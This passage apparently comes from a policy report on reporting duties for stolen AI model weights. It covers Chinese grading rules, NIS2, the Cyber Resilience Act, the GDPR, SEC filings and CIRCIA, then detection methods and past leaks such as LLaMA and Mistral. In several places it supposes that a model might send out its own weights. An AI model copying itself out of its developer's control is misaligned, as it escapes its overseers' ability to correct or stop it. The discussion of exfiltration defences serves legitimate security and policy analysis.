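If the weights are a state secret, Article 13 of the Measures replaces the ordinary procedure with separate rules, and the incident goes to the authorities responsible for state secrets. The 2023 draft of the grading guide, *网络安全事件分级指南*, listed stolen state secrets among particularly major incidents, but the final guide lists core data instead.

This exception would matter most for military and intelligence models. Some part of the Chinese government, though not necessarily the CAC, would presumably hear of such a theft quickly, but people outside the government would probably never hear of it. The exception is unlikely to apply to a commercial developer unless it works on a secret project for the state.

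### Direct economic loss

A developer that does not think its weights are important data must still determine whether their theft caused a "direct economic loss" of five million yuan. The guide does not define that term, and for stolen weights the answer depends almost entirely on which losses are counted.

Suppose a company has spent 60 million yuan training a model. A thief copies the weights, and the company spends 3 million yuan on finding out what happened, replacing passwords and rebuilding servers. Before the theft, a buyer would have paid 400 million yuan for the model. Afterwards nobody will pay more than 250 million, because a competitor might have it too. (All these figures are invented.)

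| What counts as the loss | Amount | Grade on this test alone |
|---|---|---|
| Repair cost | 3 million yuan | General |
| Training cost | 60 million yuan | Major |
| Fall in market value | 150 million yuan | Particularly major |

The same theft can therefore receive either the lowest or the highest grade. Under the first measure, the company need not report the theft to the CAC, but under the third, the national CAC should learn of it within five hours of the company becoming aware of it.

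Repair cost fits the word "direct" best. The theft did not cause the training expense, which the company had already paid, and the company still has the model. The fall in market value does result from the theft, but it depends on what buyers expect to earn in future, which sounds more like an indirect loss, and it would be nearly impossible to estimate in four hours. Training cost becomes a more sensible measure if the thief publishes the weights, since the company would then have lost most of what it paid for. These are inferences from an undefined phrase, and a regulator might disagree.

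Losses can still reach the threshold under the narrow measure. If the company in the example pays outside investigators another 2 million yuan, its loss is exactly 5 million and the theft becomes a relatively major incident. The duty to report might then arise weeks after the alarm, and a company that investigated less thoroughly might never reach the threshold. A large developer that had to rebuild part of a computing cluster would probably pass 5 million yuan easily.

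In *数据安全事件频发，企业如何防御？（下）*, 李, 黄 and 赵 (2026), three lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, describe the 5 million yuan threshold as one of the easier ones for companies to reach. They advise companies to decide in advance how to measure losses so that they can grade an incident quickly. This advice is sensible, but it also means that the affected company, which has the most to lose from publicity, chooses the method, at least until a regulator examines it.

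### The general clause on threats

The general clause seems the most convincing reason to report the theft of a dangerous model, because it requires only a relatively serious threat, without any protected class of data or minimum loss.

A stolen model that can find and exploit weaknesses in other people's software plausibly threatens social order once a criminal group has it, even before the group attacks anyone. The clause on threats to social order would probably not cover the theft of a small model that summarises customer complaints. California's SB 1047 tried to draw roughly the same distinction with its test of increased risk. Grading stolen weights this way makes more sense than grading them by what the file cost.

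The clause is weak because it gives the developer no numerical threshold. Staff must decide within hours whether a threat is "relatively serious". They may disagree in good faith, and they know that a high grade will bring in the authorities. A cautious company would report, particularly as the Measures punish late and missing reports but contain no penalty for grading an incident too high. A company that wanted to avoid attention could grade the incident "general" and record its reasons, hoping that it would not have to show them to anyone.

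### Thefts graded as general

If the theft is only a general incident, the developer probably does not have to report it under the Measures. The reporting duty in Article 4 refers to the three higher grades. *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), a guide from Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO, interprets the article this way, as does Morgan Lewis.

Latham & Watkins disagree. They argue that the deadlines do not depend on the grade, so an operator would technically have to report even a general incident within four hours. AnJie Broad found that the official reporting website offered only the three higher grades, which suggests that the CAC does not expect reports of general incidents, but pointed out that the Measures contain no explicit exemption. The firm advises cautious companies to report anyway until the CAC clarifies the point. (JETRO's copy of the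 form, from the CAC's reporting channel on the messaging app WeChat, does have a box for general incidents. That makes it possible to report one, but does not show that anybody must.)

The wording of Article 4 favours JETRO's view. It would also be strange for the government to publish a detailed grading guide if every incident had to be reported within the same period.

### Telling the police

A company may have to report a theft to the police even if it is too minor to report to the CAC. Article 4 requires operators to report suspected crimes promptly to the police, though arguably only when the incident is already reportable under that article. 李 and colleagues point to an older regulation on the security of computer systems. Its Article 14 gives a company 24 hours to tell the local police if somebody has illegally broken into a computer system. That duty does not depend on the CAC's grades.

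In the running example, if the alarm revealed a break-in, the developer would have until 9 a.m. on 11 March to tell the police. It would not need to calculate its losses or decide whether the weights were important data. For theft by an outsider, this is probably the rule that most dependably requires a report to a Chinese authority.

It is less dependable for the other events. An employee with permission to open the file has not clearly broken into anything, although copying it for a competitor would probably still be a suspected crime. An accidental leak may involve no crime, and there may be no human suspect if a model sends out its own weights. A developer that graded either of these as general might not have to report it to anyone.

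Article 77 of the amended Cybersecurity Law also allows the authorities to pursue people abroad who harm China's cybersecurity and, in serious cases, to freeze their assets. But the local police may not recognise what a stolen model could do, and may not pass the report to an authority that would.

If a thief reached the weights through a security defect in the developer's network products or services, the developer might have to report the defect but not the theft. Under the Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since January 2025, companies have 24 hours to report such defects if they threaten national security or the public interest. Latham & Watkins consider this rule broader than the Reporting Measures because it covers risks that have not yet caused an incident. 李 and colleagues mention another rule that gives companies two days to report vulnerabilities in network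 products to the industry ministry.

### The industry ministry's plan

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) has its own plan for data incidents, the *工业和信息化领域数据安全事件应急预案（试行）*, which has applied since 1 November 2024. It covers companies that handle data in industry and information technology but does not define this group further. The group plausibly includes a developer that sells access to its software over a network, though this is an inference. According to AnJie Broad, industry-specific reporting rules apply in addition to the CAC's, so the developer might have to report the same theft twice.

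The plan suits stolen weights better than the CAC's Measures, partly because of how it defines a data security incident. The definition covers leaking, altering, destroying, or illegally obtaining or using data, where this harms national security, the public interest or the lawful rights of people or organisations. Because organisations are included, a theft that harms only the developer can still qualify.

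The plan also has four grades, and companies must report incidents in the top three. A theft of either important or general data is relatively major, and so reportable, if it poses a fairly serious threat to national security, social order, the economy and the public interest. The developer can therefore decide that a theft of its weights is reportable without first deciding whether the weights are important data.

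The ministry's financial thresholds are much higher than the CAC's. A loss is relatively major from 50 million yuan, major from 100 million and particularly major from 1 billion. In the earlier example, the theft would be relatively major if the loss were measured by the training cost of 60 million yuan, major if measured by the fall in value of 150 million, and general if measured by the repair cost of 3 million. A repair cost of 10 million yuan would be large enough to report to the CAC but not, on that ground alone, to the ministry.

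A company that finds an incident must grade it at once and, if it appears relatively major or worse, immediately report it to the local industry regulator. The same duty applies if the company thinks such an incident may happen. This could cover a developer that suspects its weights have been stolen but cannot yet prove it. It might also cover a failed break-in if the attackers seemed likely to return. The Measures have no equivalent duty because they apply to incidents that have already happened.

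If the local regulator thinks the incident is major or worse, it has 10 minutes to telephone the ministry's data security team and 30 minutes to send a written report. The template has fields for the data's type, class and size, and "research and development" is one of the types listed. A developer could report stolen weights on this form without much difficulty, though the people who drafted it may never have considered weights.

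The plan also requires regulators to promptly publish any warnings that concern the public and, in a relatively major incident, to alert other areas that might be affected. For stolen weights, this could mean warning hospitals or banks before any attacks take place, if regulators understood what the model could do.

### The Data Security Law and penalties

Article 29 of the Data Security Law separately requires a company that suffers a data security incident to act immediately to limit it, promptly inform users, and report to the relevant authorities. Unlike the Measures, Article 29 sets no minimum grade for reporting. One could therefore argue that a developer must report every theft of weights, since weights are surely data.

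Article 29 of the Data Security Law requires reports "in accordance with regulations". JETRO describes the Measures as lower-level rules that detail the duties in the main laws. If the Measures leave out general incidents, Article 29 probably does not require reporting them either. The argument for reporting every theft is stronger where no detailed rule applies, but a developer would then have little guidance on whom to tell or how soon.

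According to China Briefing's *Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules in Effect November 1*, a company that fails to report under the Data Security Law may face a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (about $7,000 to $70,000). That is trivial for a company with a valuable model. Under the tougher amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, authorities can fine a company as soon as it breaks its security or reporting duties. Previously, they could do so only if the company had refused to correct the problem or had caused harm. If the violation has serious consequences, such as a very large data leak, the maximum fine is 10 million yuan for the company and 1 million for each person responsible.

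AnJie Broad mention a much larger penalty, up to 5 per cent of annual revenue, under the Personal Information Protection Law. It could apply if the thief also took users' conversations, but probably not if the thief took only the weights. The fines on individuals may do more to encourage reporting, because an executive who keeps quiet risks having to pay one.

Article 11 of the Measures also allows the authorities to reduce or waive penalties for an operator that had reasonable protection, followed its emergency plan, limited the damage and reported on time. This gives a developer some reason to report a theft, but less if its poor security made the theft easy, because reporting on time does not by itself earn leniency.

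### Model theft in Chinese AI rules and standards

Article 20, a new article on AI in the amended Cybersecurity Law, commits the state to supporting AI research, monitoring risks and strengthening safety supervision. JETRO regards it as a statement of principle that places no direct duty on most companies, so it does not make weight theft reportable.

TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, has published an emergency guide for generative AI services. China Law & Practice's *Practical Guidelines for Cybersecurity Standards* (2025) dates it to 15 September 2025, four days after the CAC adopted the Measures. According to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025), the guide sorts incidents into ten categories, including data leaks and cyberattacks, and grades them by factors such as the importance of the AI service and its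 data and the severity of business losses. A theft of weights would fit either the data leak or the cyberattack category, and the grading factors could help a developer judge how serious it was. But the guide is practical guidance, so a developer's legal duty to report still depends on the Measures and the laws behind them.

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 is also guidance, so even a clear warning in it about model theft would not oblige anyone to report a theft. A regulator could, however, cite such a warning to argue that a theft was a serious threat.

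SAMR's national standard for generative AI services, *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), has chapters on training data, model security and security measures, but none on reporting incidents. GB/T 43697 remains the most relevant of these standards because classifying weights as important data can change how their theft is graded.

### Models whose weights are already public

Some Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, publish the weights of many of their models. Rules on reporting stolen weights are largely irrelevant to these models, because anyone may download the weights and copying them is not theft. Another copy causes the developer no loss, and it would be hard to argue that published weights are confidential data whose leak endangers the state.

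The grading question remains for models that the developer has not published. A company that gives away one model may keep a stronger one for its own use, or hold back versions without safety training. If a thief took a model a week before its planned release, the company would lose little more than a short head start, and it would presumably have already decided that the model was safe enough for anyone to have. That weakens the case for reporting the theft under the general clause. The training cost would be the same if the company had meant to keep the model secret forever, which is another reason to doubt that training cost is the right measure of loss.

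If the theft was reportable when it happened, publishing the weights afterwards would not cancel the duty to report it. The four-hour deadline would have passed long before most companies could prepare a release.

Publishing the weights also does not exempt a developer from reporting if an intruder alters them. For example, someone could break into the developer's distribution server and replace the model with a version that inserts security holes into any software it writes. Thousands of users might then download the altered model, even though nothing secret was stolen. The grading guide covers tampering as well as theft, and its general clause could apply. The developer would also have to report the intrusion to the police within 24 hours.

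## Other European and American routes by which authorities could hear of a theft

The EU and the United States, like China, have general rules on hacking, leaked personal data and product security, so a theft that falls outside SB 53 and the AI Act may still be reportable. Of the EU's rules, its main cybersecurity directive, NIS2, is the most applicable to stolen weights because it makes the loss of trade secrets reportable in itself. But almost none of the reports required by these general rules have to reach an AI regulator.

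### NIS2 and the loss of trade secrets

NIS2 requires medium-sized and large organisations in certain sectors to report "significant" incidents. For cloud companies, data centres, search engines and some other digital businesses, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) lists the incidents that qualify. These include any incident that has caused, or could cause, either the exfiltration of the company's trade secrets or a direct financial loss of more than the lower of €500,000 and 5 per cent of annual turnover.

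Weights that a developer keeps private should count as a trade secret under EU law, which requires the information to be secret, valuable because it is secret, and reasonably protected. A developer that guarded its weights carelessly might fail the last condition, which would give the least secure companies an argument for not reporting. The duty to report does not require that anyone was hurt or that a service failed. It could also apply when an intruder reached the weights but can't be shown to have copied them, because an incident only has to be capable of leading to exfiltration. The test does not depend on who took the secret, so it covers insiders and probably self-exfiltration.

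The financial test is also easier to apply than China's, since the regulation explains what direct loss includes. Investigators' fees, legal advice, overtime and lost revenue count, but fines and security upgrades do not. A frontier developer could easily spend €500,000 investigating a theft.

It is harder to say whether an AI developer is one of the listed businesses. The obvious category is cloud computing, which, according to *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text*, includes software sold as an online service. A developer that sells businesses metered access to a model on its own servers seems to fit. Oxford Law Blogs argues that a customer paying for such access is essentially buying computing power, though it is discussing the definition of a data processing service in another law, the EU Data Act.

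A chatbot might also be classified as a search engine, though this is not settled for either ChatGPT or Claude. *OpenAI's cybersecurity is probably regulated by NIS*, a LessWrong post by a self-described non-lawyer, argues that ChatGPT might qualify under the older NIS rules because it can search the web and return links. The post describes Anthropic's position as less clear, partly because its Claude models could not browse the web at the time.

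Amazon, Microsoft and Google are clearly cloud providers, and they store other companies' weights as well as their own. If a thief copies a customer's weights, the host has not lost its own trade secret, but a separate test covers malicious actions that compromise the confidentiality of data "related to the provision of" a cloud service. That phrase probably covers customers' stored files, so a host might have to report a theft even if the developer did not. SB 53, by contrast, places no duty on a company that only stores weights. It is less clear whether a break-in at an American data centre counts when the host also serves European customers.

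A company has 24 hours to send an early warning, 72 hours to send a fuller notification and a month to send a final report, according to a legal commentary on the Hugging Face attack published by Mondaq. The first two periods start once the company has made a prompt initial assessment and is reasonably certain that a significant incident has occurred. In the running example, the early warning is due on 11 March if the developer becomes reasonably certain on the day of the alarm, and on 31 March if it becomes so only when investigators confirm the theft.

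The warning goes to the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) or another national cybersecurity authority. The implementing regulation does not require that authority to tell the AI Office. A national agency could therefore know about a theft several days before the Code's five-day deadline expires, while the AI Office is still unaware of it.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products that companies supply to users in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026) explains that the duty covers products already on the market, even those the manufacturer no longer supports.

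The Act generally does not apply to software that runs only on the developer's servers, according to Commission guidance summarised in Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). But a chatbot app that people install on their phones is a product. Under the Act's official text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), a remote service is part of the product if the manufacturer developed it and the app needs it to perform one of its functions. The servers that run the model for the app would probably count as part of the product. A research cluster that holds an unreleased model probably would not, because the guidance excludes systems for the manufacturer's own operations, such as building software.

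Even if the servers count, the theft must also be "severe" to require a report. Under Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024), which reproduces the reporting rule, an incident is severe if it could weaken the product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions, or could introduce malicious code. Copying the weights doesn't change how the app works, but it lets the thief study the model privately, look for inputs that would make it reveal users' data or misuse its tools, and then try them on the app. This is a fairly good reason to report the theft if the model reads people's email or runs programs on their computers, but a poor one if it only answers general questions.

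The Act is better suited to altered weights. Its preamble gives the example of an attacker who puts malicious code into the channel a manufacturer uses for security updates. A tampered model sent through the same channel could do similar damage.

A theft could also lead to a report from a company other than the model's developer. If a thief gets into the developer's network through an unknown flaw in a firewall, the firewall's maker must report the flaw within 24 hours of learning that somebody has exploited it. The authorities would then know about the flaw but might not know that anyone had used it to take model weights.

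Manufacturers must report severe incidents on almost the same timetable as under NIS2, with an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. They report through a single online platform to the CSIRT in the country where they are mainly based and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The CSIRT then informs its counterparts in other countries where the product is available, although the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page says it may delay this for security reasons. The manufacturer must also tell affected users.

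The AI Office is not among the recipients. According to Springlex's *Article 17 Other provisions related to reporting* (2024), ENISA may choose to pass information to EU-CyCLONe, a network that handles large-scale cyber crises. Orrick says the Commission may publish guidance on how the Act and the AI Act interact. A developer that is unsure whether a theft qualifies can report it voluntarily.

### The GDPR

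The GDPR requires a company to notify its data protection authority of a personal data breach, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. The 72 hours start when the company becomes aware of the breach, even if it is still investigating. If the alarm on 10 March already made the developer aware of such a breach, its notification would be due on 13 March.

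The rule clearly applies if the thief also took users' conversations. If the thief took only the weights, it applies only if they contain personal data. Language models sometimes memorise parts of their training text, which may include personal data, and can repeat them. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, took the view in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Whether it is anonymous depends on how likely it is that someone could extract people's information from it.

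A developer that has told regulators its model is anonymous would undermine that claim by reporting the theft of the weights as a personal data breach. It therefore has a reason to conclude that no personal data was involved. If it did report, the privacy regulator would learn mainly about the risk to people in the training data, and the GDPR would not require that regulator to tell the AI Office.

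### Investors and the SEC

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must disclose material cybersecurity incidents on Form 8-K, a public filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A theft of weights alone could meet that test, since weights may be among a developer's most valuable assets.

The company must file within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, rather than of discovering the theft. It must make that decision without unreasonable delay, which leaves some room for a long internal discussion.

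The rule applies to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the developers whose weights a thief would most want, were still private in the summer of 2026, and the rule does not cover a private company until it goes public. The rule may also miss some thefts at the listed companies, because a company that earns most of its money from advertising or office software could argue that losing one model is not material to its investors.

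A Form 8-K is public, so the AI Office and Cal OES could read it directly, but so could the thief. The US Attorney General can delay publication if it would seriously endanger national security or public safety, as it easily might if a foreign government had taken a frontier model. The Justice Department would then know about the theft before the public did.

Defence contractors with security clearance must report cyber incidents to the Department of War within 72 hours, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*. This duty would probably matter to a developer with a defence contract only if the thief took the weights from a system the developer used for that work.

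### The federal infrastructure rule is not yet in force

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) could fill much of this gap, but developers have no duty under it yet. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which must write the detailed rule, sent a final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The review was still pending on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the rule's expected effective date.

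The version CISA proposed in 2024 would give companies 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident once they reasonably believe it has occurred. A substantial loss of confidentiality would be enough, so the theft of a frontier model's weights should qualify even if every service kept running. In the running example, the report would be due on 13 March or 2 April.

The proposal covers companies too large to count as small businesses in 16 sectors. A frontier AI developer would probably fall under information technology, since AI is not a separate sector. CISA estimated that the proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations. The final rule may be narrower, because industry and members of Congress have complained that the proposal is too broad.

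The reports would go to CISA, which could use them to warn other likely targets. Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026) notes that CISA could also issue subpoenas. CISA would have no obvious duty to inform Cal OES. CIRCIA is also not a natural candidate for the federal substitute that SB 53 allows, because it was written to deal with attacks on infrastructure rather than catastrophic risk from AI models.

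Until the rule takes effect, CISA encourages private companies to report voluntarily. On 9 November it introduced a more detailed form that asks, among other things, whether an insider was involved.

### California's personal data breach law

California requires businesses to notify residents if an unauthorised person acquires certain unencrypted personal information, such as a name with a Social Security number, or an email address with its password. Since January 2026, businesses have generally had to do this within 30 days of discovering the breach. If the breach affects more than 500 residents, the business must also send the Attorney General a sample of the notice within 15 days of notifying the residents.

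Weights alone almost certainly do not meet this test, even if the model could repeat someone's personal details when asked. The law would apply if the thief also took a database of customer accounts. The notice would then describe the stolen account data and would not have to mention the weights. But the Attorney General also enforces SB 53, and a notice from a frontier developer might prompt the office to ask what else the intruder had accessed.

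### Employees who decide to speak

SB 53 protects some employees who disclose information about a developer, but its conditions are hard to meet when a theft has hurt nobody. According to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the employee must reasonably believe that the developer has violated the Act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. Keeping quiet about such a theft usually doesn't violate the Act, so the employee would have to rely on the danger, for example because the stolen model could help whoever now has it make a biological weapon. The Act counts storing a model among the activities that can create catastrophic risk, which would support the employee's case.

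These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The whistleblower section's wider definition of an incident, which includes property loss, extends the protections to more security staff but does not add theft to the matters they may report. Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected crimes in some circumstances. Stealing weights is normally a crime.

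The statute protects employees who report to the Attorney General, federal authorities or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. It does not cover reports to Cal OES, so an employee who used that agency's public reporting portal would probably have to rely on the general whistleblower law for protection. The Attorney General may pass a whistleblower's report to other state agencies or the federal government but does not have to.

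Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates for the employee who used it and quarterly reports to officers and directors. Directors could learn from these reports about a theft that managers had hidden from them. A public authority would learn of it only if the board or the employee reported it.

Employees can report directly to the AI regulator through the AI Office's whistleblower tool. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower protection has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. A security engineer could report that the developer had failed to protect its weights adequately, which would be a breach whether or not the theft was a "serious incident". Whistleblower protection may be of little use to an engineer in San Francisco whose American employer dismisses them.

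### Criminal complaints and voluntary sharing

A developer can report the theft of its trade secrets to the FBI or another police force, even if only weights were taken. American law also makes attempted trade secret theft a crime, but it generally lets the victim decide whether to report, unlike the Chinese rule on computer break-ins. A company might hesitate because a trial could draw attention to its poor security, although judges can protect the trade secrets from disclosure.

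A victim can report a theft without knowing who the thief is. Hugging Face reported its July 2026 intrusion to law enforcement before anyone had identified OpenAI's models as the source. If a model takes its own weights, investigators may struggle to find anyone who has committed a crime. The Mondaq commentary discusses this problem under British computer misuse law, where prosecutors must prove what a person knew and intended. Police who received either kind of complaint would not normally have to tell an AI regulator, and might ask the developer to keep quiet while they investigated.

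Developers can also report a theft to government AI institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute or its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These institutes test frontier models, so they may understand better than the police what a stolen copy could do. But they have no general power to demand such a report or duty to pass one to Cal OES or the AI Office.

A company could also warn its competitors, since the same intruder may be inside several companies. As CISA's Chris Butera said of cyber reporting generally, "one organization's detection is another's protection". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, has an agreement for sharing information about threats. If a warning stays among its members, it may prevent another theft without any authority learning of the first.

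Companies may worry that sharing details will expose them to lawsuits. The federal Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was meant to reduce that fear by protecting companies that voluntarily share information about cyber threats. It expired on 1 October 2025, and the following month Congress extended it only until 30 January 2026, according to JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data*. When the protection depends on such short extensions, a company's lawyers have little reason to recommend contacting the government quickly.

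The table compares these routes. "AI regulator" means the AI Office for the European routes and Cal OES for the American ones.

| Route | Trigger | Deadline | Who learns | Are weights alone enough? | Must the AI regulator learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Loss of trade secrets, among others | 24 hours, then 72 hours | National cybersecurity authority | Yes, if the developer or host is covered | No |
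| Cyber Resilience Act | Severe incident affecting a product | 24 hours, then 72 hours | National CSIRT, ENISA and affected users | Doubtful | No |
| GDPR | Personal data breach | 72 hours | Data protection authority | Only if the weights contain personal data | No |
| Form 8-K | Incident material to investors | 4 business days after the decision on materiality | SEC and the public | Yes, for a listed company | No, but it can read the filing |
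| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | Substantial cyber incident | 72 hours, as proposed | CISA | Probably | No |
| California breach law | Certain personal information acquired | 30 days for residents, up to 15 more for the Attorney General | Residents and, in larger breaches, the Attorney General | Almost certainly not | No |
| SB 53 whistleblower | Violation of SB 53 or danger from catastrophic risk | None | Attorney General, federal authority or managers | Only if the theft creates such a danger or the developer broke the Act | No |
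| AI Office whistleblower | Suspected breach of the AI Act | None | AI Office | Yes, if protection was inadequate | Yes, directly |
| Criminal complaint | Suspected crime | None | Police or FBI | Yes | No |
| Voluntary sharing | The developer's choice | None | Government institute, CISA or other developers | Yes | No |

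## Whether the developer would notice: detection and past cases

The deadlines in SB 53 and the EU's Code start only when the developer learns of the incident, and China's probably does too. In the running example, an alarm sounds nine days after the thief copies the weights. A real developer might notice within minutes, after a year or not at all.

### What could reveal a copy

The most direct sign of theft is unusual outbound traffic. Frontier weights can fill terabytes, so a copy leaving the company's network may stand out. Monitoring traffic could expose an outsider who sends the weights over the internet, or a model that sends out its own weights, but not an employee who carries a copy out of the building on a drive.

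A developer is more likely to detect the employee through access logs, which record who opened a file and when. RAND points out that most people who work with weights do not need to read the whole file freely, so a developer can make them use interfaces that resist copying. Any attempt to read the complete file is then unusual enough to investigate. But if engineers routinely move the weights between servers, one more copy looks like ordinary work. Logs are also of little use if nobody reads them or the intruder can alter them.

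If its software misses a theft, the developer might still hear of it from a colleague of the thief, the police, or another company that finds the file while investigating its own break-in. The measures Anthropic listed in 2025 for protecting its weights include two-party authorisation, which requires a second employee to approve an employee's request. A thief inside the company then has to deceive or recruit a colleague, who may tell others.

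Finally, the developer may discover the theft when the model appears somewhere else. If the thief publishes the weights, the developer will probably hear within days. If the thief builds a product on them, the developer might recognise the model's habits and mistakes, but that would not prove theft, because a model trained by distillation can share them. If the thief runs the model privately, the developer may see no sign of it.

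Distillation is easier to notice because it requires repeated requests to the developer's servers. OpenAI says it disrupted a campaign that began at low volume on 1 July 2026 and surged later that month. It linked a core group of the accounts involved to people associated with the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and shared its findings with the government and through the Frontier Model Forum, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China’s Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning*.

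### File size and limits on outbound data

Suppose a model's weights fill 2 terabytes. A 1-gigabyte-per-second connection can move them in about 33 minutes, which leaves a security team hardly any time to react. If the developer limits outbound traffic to 10 megabytes per second, the same transfer takes about 2.3 days, even if the thief uses the entire allowance.

In May 2025, Anthropic announced limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights, as part of stricter protections for its most capable models. Anthropic explained that under such limits the large size of the weights helps the defender, because security systems can detect the unusual bandwidth use and block the transfer. The company expected eventually to set the limits so low that a thief would find it very difficult to finish before being detected, even after breaking into much of its network, but it did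 not claim to have reached that point. It designed the protections to stop attackers other than states.

A developer can limit outgoing data only so far, because it has to send answers to its customers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues write in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) that data centres running models often exchange hundreds of gigabytes a day with the outside world. In their example, the servers handle 1 terabyte of traffic a day, which is the size of the whole model.

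Some thefts of model weights finish before any person can intervene. Others take days or weeks, which gives the developer a chance to notice and stop them. The slowest take months or years, by which time the stolen model may no longer be worth having. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that checking the model's outgoing responses could lengthen the theft in their example from about one day to more than 200 days. They tested the method on models with up to 30 billion parameters, and a frontier developer might get different results.

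Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) conclude in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* that such checks can narrow this route but not close it, because a server has to send responses to be useful. File size is also a weaker barrier than it looks, since a thief can compress the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* nevertheless ranks upload limits among the simplest and most effective defences.

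If the transfer is slow enough for the developer to cut it off partway, the thief may have only a useless fragment of the weights, but the EU's Code would probably still require a report.

### How long intruders go undetected

Security companies call the time between a break-in and its discovery "dwell time". Mandiant, Google's incident response business, reported a median of 11 days for the intrusions it investigated in 2024 (*M-Trends 2025*). The median was 10 days when the victim found the intruder itself, 26 days when an outsider told the victim, and five days when the attackers announced themselves, as they do when they want a ransom.

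IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* gives a far longer average, 241 days, partly because it includes the time needed to contain the breach. The figure is also a mean, which a few very long intrusions can raise much more than they would a median.

The nine days in the running example are fairly typical by Mandiant's figures, but those figures may not apply to stolen weights. A ransom demand reveals an intrusion early, which lowers the median, whereas a spy who has copied a model has good reason to stay hidden. Companies often learn of a breach because their data turns up for sale or customers notice fraud, and a stolen model that is used privately may produce neither clue. The figures also exclude undiscovered intrusions.

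RAND's 2024 study of weight security was more pessimistic about detecting the best attackers. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff at frontier AI companies, and identified 38 ways of attacking systems that hold weights. RAND wrote that most advanced persistent threats, skilled groups that keep long-term access to a network, go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts also said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

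The study is more than two years old, but later work gives little reason to think the problem has gone away. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls protecting weights from the most capable attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers had committed to protecting weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public security commitments. It warned that some defences, such as securing the supply of hardware, would probably take years.

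*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft-like standard for the highest level of protection, assumes an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The EU Code's minimum assumes a group of about ten, so a developer could meet it and still have little chance of noticing an operation as large as the one in the SL5 standard.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that weights are easier to watch than research know-how because a company can keep them on a few guarded servers. Figures for companies in general may therefore understate the chance that a developer would notice a clumsy criminal trying to download a whole frontier model at once, though they probably overstate the chance that it would notice theft by a foreign intelligence service.

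### Leaks, intrusions and prosecutions since 2023

The best-known loss of model weights was the leak of LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta gave the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week after the announcement, in early March, somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them. The link was public, so Meta could discover the leak without sophisticated monitoring, and the authorities could learn of it without being notified. In June two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask about the leak.

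The French developer Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024. A model appeared on Hugging Face under an unfamiliar name, and users noticed that it resembled Mistral's. Within days Arthur Mensch, the company's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked an older model. He said the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help trace a file. RAND counts one leading model, "and arguably two", as irreversibly leaked, citing press reports of both episodes.

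In both cases, people outside the developer leaked weights they had received legitimately. Limits on outbound traffic at Meta or Mistral would probably not have helped, since the downloads that led to the leaks were authorised. Both developers found out quickly because the copies were public, so the two cases provide little evidence of how long a secret theft would stay hidden.

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The New York Times reported this in July 2024, in *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too*. The newspaper's sources said the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, so by their account no weights were taken.

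OpenAI's managers told staff and the board about the breach in April 2023. The newspaper reported that they did not tell the public or the FBI because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The public learned of the breach more than a year later. OpenAI might have reasoned differently if weights had been stolen, but the case shows that a developer can know about a serious breach and decide not to report it outside the company.

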